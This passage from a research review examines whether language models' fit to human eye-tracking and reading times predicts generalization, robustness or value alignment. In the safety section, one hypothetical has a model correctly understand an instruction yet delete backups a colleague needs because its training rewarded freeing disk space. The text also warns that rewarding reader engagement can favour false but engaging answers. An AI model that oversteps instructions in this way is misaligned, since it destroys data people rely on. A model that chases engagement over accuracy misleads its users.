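Ordinary fine-tuning can separate them too. Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, trained a small model on conversations between children and their caregivers, then tuned copies of it to give better replies. Two of the six copies are particularly informative:

| Model | Eye-tracking score | BLiMP | Entity Tracking |
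|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 3.88 | 56.05 | 30.66 |
| Tuned to prefer replies written by a larger model over random ones | 1.16 | 55.51 | 31.29 |
| Tuned to use the same words as a larger model's reply | 3.43 | 55.14 | 16.20 |

The first kind of tuning removed most of the model's agreement with readers but hardly affected the other two scores. The second nearly halved its score for tracking objects, to below the 20% expected from guessing, but barely changed its agreement with readers. BLiMP is less informative here because the model started only six points above chance, so its score had little room to fall. Each result also comes from a single training run.

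### Training a model to match reading times

If closer agreement with readers caused better generalization, training a model to agree with them should improve its other abilities. Kiegeland, Wilcox and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse-Engineering the Reader*, tried this with three sizes of GPT-2. Their method repeats three steps:

1. Calculate the surprisal of each word in a batch of text that people have read.
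2. Find the regression that best predicts people's gaze durations from surprisal, word length and word frequency.
3. Adjust the model's parameters to reduce the error that remains.

The training can also include a penalty for moving too far from the original model's predictions. With r for the negative of the remaining squared error, the training maximises

r − λ × (divergence from the original model)

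where a larger λ keeps the model closer to its starting point.

Tuning improved the fit on held-out text. The largest gain was 81%, for the largest GPT-2 on ZuCo, though in absolute terms the fit rose only from 11.7 to 21.2 millinats per word. Kiegeland and colleagues used the best value each model reached on the test data during training, which exaggerates the gains somewhat. As a control, they tuned models on random reading times. Measured the same way, the gain from this tuning never exceeded about 9%, so chance does not explain the larger gains.

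The models' other abilities did not improve. Perplexity generally rose, and accuracy fell slightly on BLiMP and on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can use a whole passage to predict its last word. The models' writing also tended to become more repetitive. After tuning on Provo, the share of distinct words in text from the medium-sized GPT-2 fell from 84% to 68%. The penalty reduced both the damage and the gain in fit. Yoshida and colleagues saw a similar rise in perplexity when they tuned GPT-2 on garden-path delays.

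This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the fit themselves, but it doesn't prove that human-like predictions harm a model. Tuning on a small amount of text can damage a model whatever the training goal, and the researchers had only about 1,100 words from Provo to train on. Comparing BLiMP scores after tuning on real and on random reading times would help tell the two explanations apart.

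Other uses of gaze data may work better. Kiegeland and colleagues cite earlier studies in which tuning on eye-tracking or brain data improved performance on language tasks, though in one of them a program had generated the eye movements. To credit such gains to human reading, researchers need to show that real gaze helps more than shuffled gaze or weights based only on word length and frequency. Marking long and rare words might help a small model even if nobody had read the sentence. Even then, a gain would show only that gaze data contain useful information, not that a model that already agrees with readers is better at other things.

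### Robustness

None of these studies tested whether models that fit reading times better also give more stable answers when a text is edited in ways that should not matter. They therefore provide no direct evidence that agreement with readers predicts robustness, and only a few of their results are even indirectly relevant.

Kiegeland and colleagues tuned each model on one dataset and tested it on all three, which shows whether the improved agreement holds for different readers and texts. The table gives the gain in fit across the three sizes of GPT-2.

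| Tuned on | Tested on Dundee | Tested on Provo | Tested on ZuCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dundee (newspaper articles) | 33–55% | 5–31% | 12–37% |
| Provo (short mixed passages) | 23–30% | 16–45% | 6–20% |
| ZuCo (film reviews and Wikipedia) | 9–17% | 2–6% | 42–81% |

Some of the gain usually carried over to other corpora, most clearly from Dundee and Provo. But the models tuned on ZuCo improved most on ZuCo and hardly at all on Provo, where the gain was no larger than random reading times could produce. Agreement with one group of readers on one kind of text can therefore fail to extend to other readers and texts, which makes it a doubtful guide to a model's stability elsewhere.

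COMPS may also offer evidence about robustness, because some of its items include an unrelated concept that might distract the model. In 2026, entries with better reading scores tended to do worse on COMPS. But all ten entries scored between 52 and 55, close to the 50 expected from guessing, so the ranking may be mostly noise.

Wilcox, Hu and colleagues describe a better test for misleading cues, the Mixed Signals Generalization Set, which was part of the first BabyLM challenge in 2023. Researchers fine-tune a model on sentences whose labels fit both a rule of grammar and a superficial pattern. For example, every sentence labelled "yes" might have a main verb ending in "-ing" and also contain the word "the". They then test the model on sentences where the two rules give different answers, to see which rule it learned. The challenge did not score how well models match human reading until 2025,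 and by then it no longer included this test. Participants have to publish their models, so anyone could now run both tests on the same models.

Agreement with readers may well be a disappointing predictor of generalization and robustness, because much of the fit to reading times comes from word statistics, which are superficial patterns that a robust model should ignore when they conflict with grammar or meaning.

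### What would establish a link

A link between agreement with readers and generalization or robustness is still plausible in some circumstances. Among small models, those that predict text better tend to match human reading more closely and do better on language tasks, so a reading score might be a rough guide to their general quality. Perplexity would probably be a better guide, and it needs no human data. But people's eye movements may contain information that perplexity doesn't capture. Readers look longer at the words they need for a task, and a model that relied on the same words would have less chance to rely on accidental cues. The fading-memory study suggests that a limit shared with people can help a model learn, though in that study the limit made the model's fit to reading times worse.

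To test robustness, researchers could measure how much accuracy each model loses when they add typing errors, swap names or insert irrelevant phrases, then check whether reading-time fit predicts that loss after controlling for perplexity and accuracy on the original text. They would need about 85 models for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .3. Many of the models should be the same size, because reading-time fit gets worse as large models grow, which could hide a link with robustness.

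An experiment could go further by tuning three copies of the same model:

- one on real reading times
- one on reading times shuffled between words of similar length and frequency
- one on the same text without any reading times

If only the first copy became more robust, the benefit would have to come from something in human reading beyond word length and frequency. The shuffled copy is a stricter control than the random reading times that Kiegeland and colleagues used, because random times also remove the tendency for long and rare words to take longer to read.

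Researchers should also have people read the edited texts, because it is not always obvious which changes should matter. If readers slow down at "soundtrak" but still understand the sentence, a robust model can also assign the misspelling a low probability, as long as its answer stays the same.

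## Does agreement with readers say anything about values or safety?

Premise 5 also requires agreement on ordinary text to carry over to judgments, such as which of two answers is better or whether a request is acceptable. This part matters most for safety, because developers want AI systems to act in line with people's intentions and values, a goal they call alignment. Reading researchers also use "alignment" to mean a match with human gaze or brain activity, so a paper can report closer alignment with humans without testing a model's values.

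### What a long look can mean

People with the same gaze pattern can reach opposite judgments, because difficulty, interest, approval and disapproval can all make someone look longer at a phrase. Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how to keep a teenager safe online, and the answer includes "You could read her messages without telling her." Two readers spend longest on "without telling her", but one thinks this is a sensible precaution and the other thinks it is a betrayal. A third reader, who is still learning English, spends just as long on the phrase because he has to work out who isn't telling whom.

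A judgment may also leave no trace in the eye movements. De Langis and Kang (2022), in *A Comparative Study on Textual Saliency of Styles from Eye Tracking*, mention that gaze does not reflect the retrieval of memories, a known exception to the rule that the eye rests on whatever the mind is processing. A reader who rejects the advice because she remembers her own parents doing this may not look at the phrase any longer than usual.

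Davidson found that models reason for longer about content moderation cases that take people longer. This finding has a similar limit, because a model and a moderator can both take a long time over a post and then reach different decisions about whether to remove it.

### Gaze on better and worse chatbot answers

The closest evidence comes from OASST-ETC, a dataset in which Lopez-Cardona and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 24 people reading chatbot answers. Each person judged 30 pairs of answers. The researchers then compared gaze on preferred and rejected answers, using the preference labels from the original collection rather than the readers' own choices.

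People looked slightly longer at the words of rejected answers, with a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations in total reading time per word. If such differences follow a normal distribution, the rejected answer had the longer time per word in about 58% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

Even this small difference may have little to do with disapproval. Preferred answers were much longer, and people may skim a long answer faster. The researchers also repeated the comparison with synthetic gaze from a program that predicts reading times from the text alone. The program does not evaluate the answers, but its predicted total reading times differed in the same direction, by .12 standard deviations. Its predicted first fixations differed by .22, slightly more than the human ones (.18). So part of the human difference probably comes from the wording of the answers.

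A newer study, *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite pattern. In it, 59 online workers questioned chatbots while webcams tracked their gaze and software recorded their mouse movements. They tended to spend more time on the answers they preferred and to read further into them.

Both results can be right, because one concerns time per word and the other total time. For example, a reader might spend 0.50 seconds per word on a preferred answer of 80 words and 0.56 on a rejected answer of 50 words. The reader then looks longer at each rejected word, but spends 40 seconds on the preferred answer and 28 on the rejected one. More looking can therefore indicate approval or disapproval, depending on the measure. Gaze also depends on screen layout. Chang and colleagues' users concentrated on the opening words of the answer on the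 right, but on the top middle of the answer on the left.

In OASST-ETC, Lopez-Cardona and colleagues also compared readers' gaze with models' attention. How well the two matched differed more clearly between preferred and rejected answers in left-to-right models than in models like BERT. Some versions of BERT matched gaze better on the rejected answers, so a closer match did not consistently indicate a better answer.

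### Reward models that use gaze

Gaze could still help to predict preferences, even if its meaning is unclear. Chatbot developers often train a reward model, which gives each answer a score, on pairs of answers that people have compared. They then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the predicted probability that people prefer A is

P(A preferred) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

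Scores of 2 and 1, for example, give a probability of 73%.

In *Seeing Eye to AI*, Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024) added reading times to the input of reward models built on three open models. They tested how often the reward models scored the preferred answer higher, using OASST1, which supplied the answers in OASST-ETC, and HelpSteer2, whose answers are rated for helpfulness.

| Data | Base model | Text only | Best version with reading times |
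|---|---|---|---|
| OASST1 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 65.9% | 70.2% |
| OASST1 | Llama 3 8B | 65.5% | 71.5% |
| OASST1 | Mistral 7B | 66.3% | 71.0% |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 54.7% | 62.3% |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama 3 8B | 53.3% | 62.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | Mistral 7B | 54.1% | 58.7% |

The best versions gained 4 to 9 percentage points. Picking the best version exaggerates the gain, but even the weakest version in these tests gained 1.3 points.

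However, the reading times came from small networks trained on eye-tracking collections such as ZuCo and Provo, not from people reading these answers. These predictions depended only on the text, which the reward model already had, so they could not add information about how any reader reacted. They may only have marked the long and rare words, and the researchers did not compare them with word lengths or shuffled reading times.

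The reward models also improved on RewardBench, a test that includes safety prompts. Mistral's overall accuracy rose from 41.2% to 60.5%. The text-only version scored below the 50% expected from guessing, so much of the gain may be a recovery from a bad starting point.

Chang and colleagues' study is more informative because it used real gaze data. They trained reward models with different kinds of feedback, then used each reward model's predictions to train eight small language models. GPT-4.1 mini scored the resulting answers from 1 to 10.

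| Information given to the reward model | Accuracy at predicting preferences | Gain in answer score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 55.5% | .12 |
| Gaze, without mouse | 60.9% | .11 |
| Mouse, without gaze | 62.7% | .35 |
| Mouse and gaze | 64.2% | .19 |

Gaze helped predict preferences, but mouse movements helped more. For training language models, gaze without mouse data was no better than text alone, and adding gaze to the mouse data reduced the gain. The useful signals were mostly how long people spent on an answer and how far into it they read. Mouse movements capture much of this because people have to scroll through a long answer. This suggests that the reward model was measuring interest in the answer, which it could do without processing words in any way like a person.

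Rewarding a model for interesting its readers is risky because a false answer can be as engaging as a true one. Chang and colleagues chose topics that users had probably heard of but did not know well, so users would often have been unable to tell the two apart. The researchers also warn that their results might encourage companies to track mouse or eye movements without consent.

Other studies that use gaze to align models test narrower abilities. Kiegeland (2024), in *The Pupil Becomes the Master*, used eye-tracking feedback to control whether a model's text sounds positive or negative. Bondar (2025), in *AlEYEgnment*, used it to improve judgments of whether sentences are grammatical. Neither task tests whether a model shares people's values.

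### Which words make a text polite?

Politeness is closer to a social judgment, and de Langis and Kang tested whether people look at the words that express it. Twenty people read short texts in blocks of ten. The researchers told them that all the texts in a block would be of one kind (polite, impolite, positive or negative), but two of the ten did not match. For example, a block described as polite contained two impolite texts. The researchers expected readers to look longer at the words that surprised them.

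De Langis and Kang compared the gaze results with two other measures. Annotators had highlighted the words they thought gave each text its style, and a gradient method had scored how much each word influenced a BERT model trained to classify style. On each measure, de Langis and Kang counted a short stretch of text as salient if it scored above the median. They then calculated the overlap between two measures by dividing the number of stretches that were salient on both by the number that were salient on at least one. The overlap between gaze and either of the other measures was only .26 to .31.

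That is about what chance would produce. If two unrelated measures each label half of the text, they both label a quarter of it, and at least one of them labels three quarters:

.25 / .75 ≈ .33

For three unrelated measures, the expected overlap is (1/8) / (7/8) ≈ .14, and the study found .05 to .06. Ties would change the expected overlap, since annotators probably left many stretches unmarked. But most correlations between the scores were also close to 0, so de Langis and Kang seem too generous in describing gaze as a bridge between people's judgments and the model's.

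In "Thank you for your kind comment", annotators highlighted "thank you" as the polite part, while readers looked more at "your kind comment", perhaps because people recognise "thank you" at a glance and then look for what the writer is grateful for. The annotators and readers were different people, but the example shows how the words people name as important can differ from the words they look at. A model that copied the readers' gaze would miss the words the annotators highlighted.

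The surprising style also had only a weak effect on total reading time. Its t-value, which measures how clearly an effect stands out from noise, was 2.4, compared with 31.9 for word length. Telling GPT-3 which words readers had lingered on usually made little difference to how well it classified the style.

### What training on human preferences does to the match

If agreement with readers tracked human values, training a model to behave as people want should increase that agreement. Developers usually start with instruction tuning, further training on examples of requests and good responses. Many then use a reward model to train on human preferences.

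In *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin (2023) compared how well tuned models and their base models fit human reading times. The table shows the fit of surprisal for the open models, where higher values mean a better fit.

| Model | Dundee, base | Dundee, tuned | Natural Stories, base | Natural Stories, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 10.33 | 8.97 | 6.41 | 7.07 |
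| Llama 2 13B | 9.44 | 9.13 | 5.44 | 5.93 |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.21 | 8.67 | 4.51 | 5.60 |
| Falcon 7B | 9.08 | 11.18 | 7.61 | 8.54 |
| Falcon 40B | 8.53 | 9.06 | 5.35 | 5.49 |

The two GPT-3.5 models fitted worse than GPT-3 on both datasets. Across these 14 comparisons, the tuned models fitted better in eight and worse in six, so tuning had no consistent effect.

Kuribayashi and colleagues found a clearer pattern when they took perplexity into account. Tuning generally makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text, which raises its perplexity. Among base models of this kind, higher perplexity goes with a better fit to readers. In 32 of 34 cases across models, datasets and related measures, tuned models fit readers less well than this trend would suggest. For example, tuning raised the perplexity of Llama 2 7B on Dundee from 76 to 153, about the same as that of the untuned OPT 2.7B, but the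 tuned Llama's fit was 8.97, compared with 9.52 for OPT.

One likely reason is that tuned models learn to predict what a helpful assistant would write, which is a poor guide to what comes next in a newspaper. Some prompts improved the tuned models' fit to human reading behaviour, but small base models still matched it better.

In *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain*, Aw, Montariol and colleagues (2023) tested 25 models, 17 of them instruction-tuned. They measured how well each model's internal activity predicted brain scans of people reading or listening to text, and how closely its word-by-word perplexity correlated with self-paced reading times. Instruction tuning improved the match with brain scans by 6.2% on average, but generally not the match with reading times.

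The contrast may partly come from the methods, because Aw and colleagues used each model's best layer for the brain scans but its final predictions for the reading times. The brain result is also not clear evidence of shared values. A Llama model trained on the same examples without the instructions also came to match the brain scans better, though by less. Larger models matched the scans better (r = .95), as did models that scored higher on a test of world knowledge (r = .81), and a model can know a lot about the world whatever its values are.

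In OASST-ETC, preference training did not bring models' attention closer to readers' gaze. The base version of Llama 3.1 generally matched gaze better than its instruction-tuned version or a reward model built from it, even though people in the study were choosing between answers, much as a reward model does.

Tuning therefore doesn't reliably raise or lower the match with readers. It can greatly change how a model responds to requests without a corresponding change in reading-time fit, so the two kinds of alignment don't always change together.

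### From reading like a person to acting as expected

In their review of how researchers use gaze in language models, Lopez-Cardona and colleagues list 23 studies by application. Two concern alignment with human preferences, one concerns hate speech and one concerns detecting false statements by models. None is a safety assessment. The following argument is therefore hypothetical, but a developer with a high reading score could easily make it:

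1. The model's attention or surprisal matches human reading, so the model attends to text like a reader.
2. It attends like a reader, so it understands instructions as people do.
3. It understands instructions as people do, so it will act as people expect.

Suppose a model is told "Delete the old backups unless Maria still needs them", and its attention is highest on the words that people look at longest.

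The first step depends on premises 1 and 2. The match may only reflect that "backups" is longer and rarer than "the". Even if it reflects more, the attention heads behind it may contribute little to the output, since removing gaze-like heads can do less damage than removing random ones.

At the second step, premises 3 and 4 fail. People can look at every word for a normal amount of time and still misunderstand who has to decide what Maria needs. A system can also match human gaze without adapting to its task as people do. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues, 2026) found this with images, comparing the gaze of 49 people with the attention of four captioning models. Some people described the whole image, while others said what a person in it was paying attention to.

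| | Match with human gaze, relative to agreement between people | Correlation between attention in the two tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a recurrent network writing the caption | 81–89% | .75 and .77 |
| Models with a transformer writing the caption | 47–74% | .34 and .35 |
| People | 100% | .66 |

The models that matched human gaze best changed their attention less between tasks than people did, and they spread it widely over the image. Someone who looked only at how well they matched gaze would have called these models the most human-like and missed both differences.

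The third step depends on premise 5 and would fail even if the model interpreted the instruction perfectly. A model might correctly identify the backups Maria needs and still delete them because its training rewarded it for freeing disk space. Reading data contain no information about which goal will determine what the model does.

### How a high score could mislead

A researcher who compares many attention heads with human gaze can find a good match by chance. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads. If none were related to gaze and their scores were independent, the best would still typically reach a rank correlation of about .45 on a single 50-word text. With 5,000 words it would reach only about .05, so the risk of a chance match is greatest in short demonstrations.

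Christian and colleagues guarded against this by choosing the best head on some images and testing it on others. The same head matched best every time, so the match is unlikely to be luck. But each of their transformers had 32 such heads, and a good match in one doesn't show how the other 31 behave.

The same problem affects reward models. Chang and colleagues chose the 50 most useful features using all their data, then tested on parts of the same data. This probably inflated their 64.2% accuracy, since accuracy was 60.7% when they kept every feature.

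An average over mostly easy text can hide poor agreement on the cases that matter. Suppose a model has a correlation of .7 with readers on 990 ordinary sentences and 0 on ten ambiguous instructions. Its average over all 1,000 items is .693, barely below .7, even though the ten instructions may be the only items where a misunderstanding would cause serious harm.

Developers could also train a model to get a high score, which would make the score a worse guide to whatever it was meant to indicate. Researchers have already tuned GPT-2 to fit reading times much better without improving its other abilities. Releasing whichever version scored highest would cause a milder form of the same problem, even if the developer never trained on reading data.

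Finally, reviewers could trust a heatmap too much because it highlights the words they expect. A reviewer who sees "thank you" highlighted in a polite message may conclude that the model understood why the message is polite. But readers often looked at other words in such messages, so the heatmap matches the reviewer's idea of what matters and may not match where people look or how the model processes the text.

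### What the comparison is good for

Reading data can show where models and people differ. If people repeatedly reread a sentence that a model predicts easily, the sentence may be confusing in a way that the model's surprisal does not reflect. Developers could collect such sentences and test whether the model asks for clarification when one appears in an instruction.

Another use is estimating how hard a text will be for people to read. Surprisal predicts where readers slow down in ordinary prose, so a writer could use it to find difficult passages in a medicine leaflet, although it would underestimate the difficulty of sentences that readers initially misinterpret. Chang and colleagues also cite a 2026 study that used gaze data to guide models towards text that is easier or harder to read.

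A match can also suggest an experiment. If readers' eyes return to "unless" and an attention head gives that word high weight, researchers can switch off that head and see whether the model starts to ignore exceptions.

### A poor match is not a sign of danger

A poor fit to human reading times also doesn't show that a model is dangerous. Large models often fit badly because they predict names and facts better than readers do. Tuned models fit worse than base models with the same perplexity, even though developers tune them partly to make them follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. A safety test that penalised a poor fit could therefore favour a small, untuned model that cannot reliably follow instructions.

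Human readers also differ in how closely they match a model. Multilingual BERT's attention matched the reading of English learners more closely than that of native speakers, but this is no reason to think native speakers have worse values.

Some differences from human readers are desirable. A person who is told not to contact a customer and then reads 200 pages of correspondence might forget the instruction by the end. A model that still follows the instruction after reading the same pages is less like a human reader, but safer.
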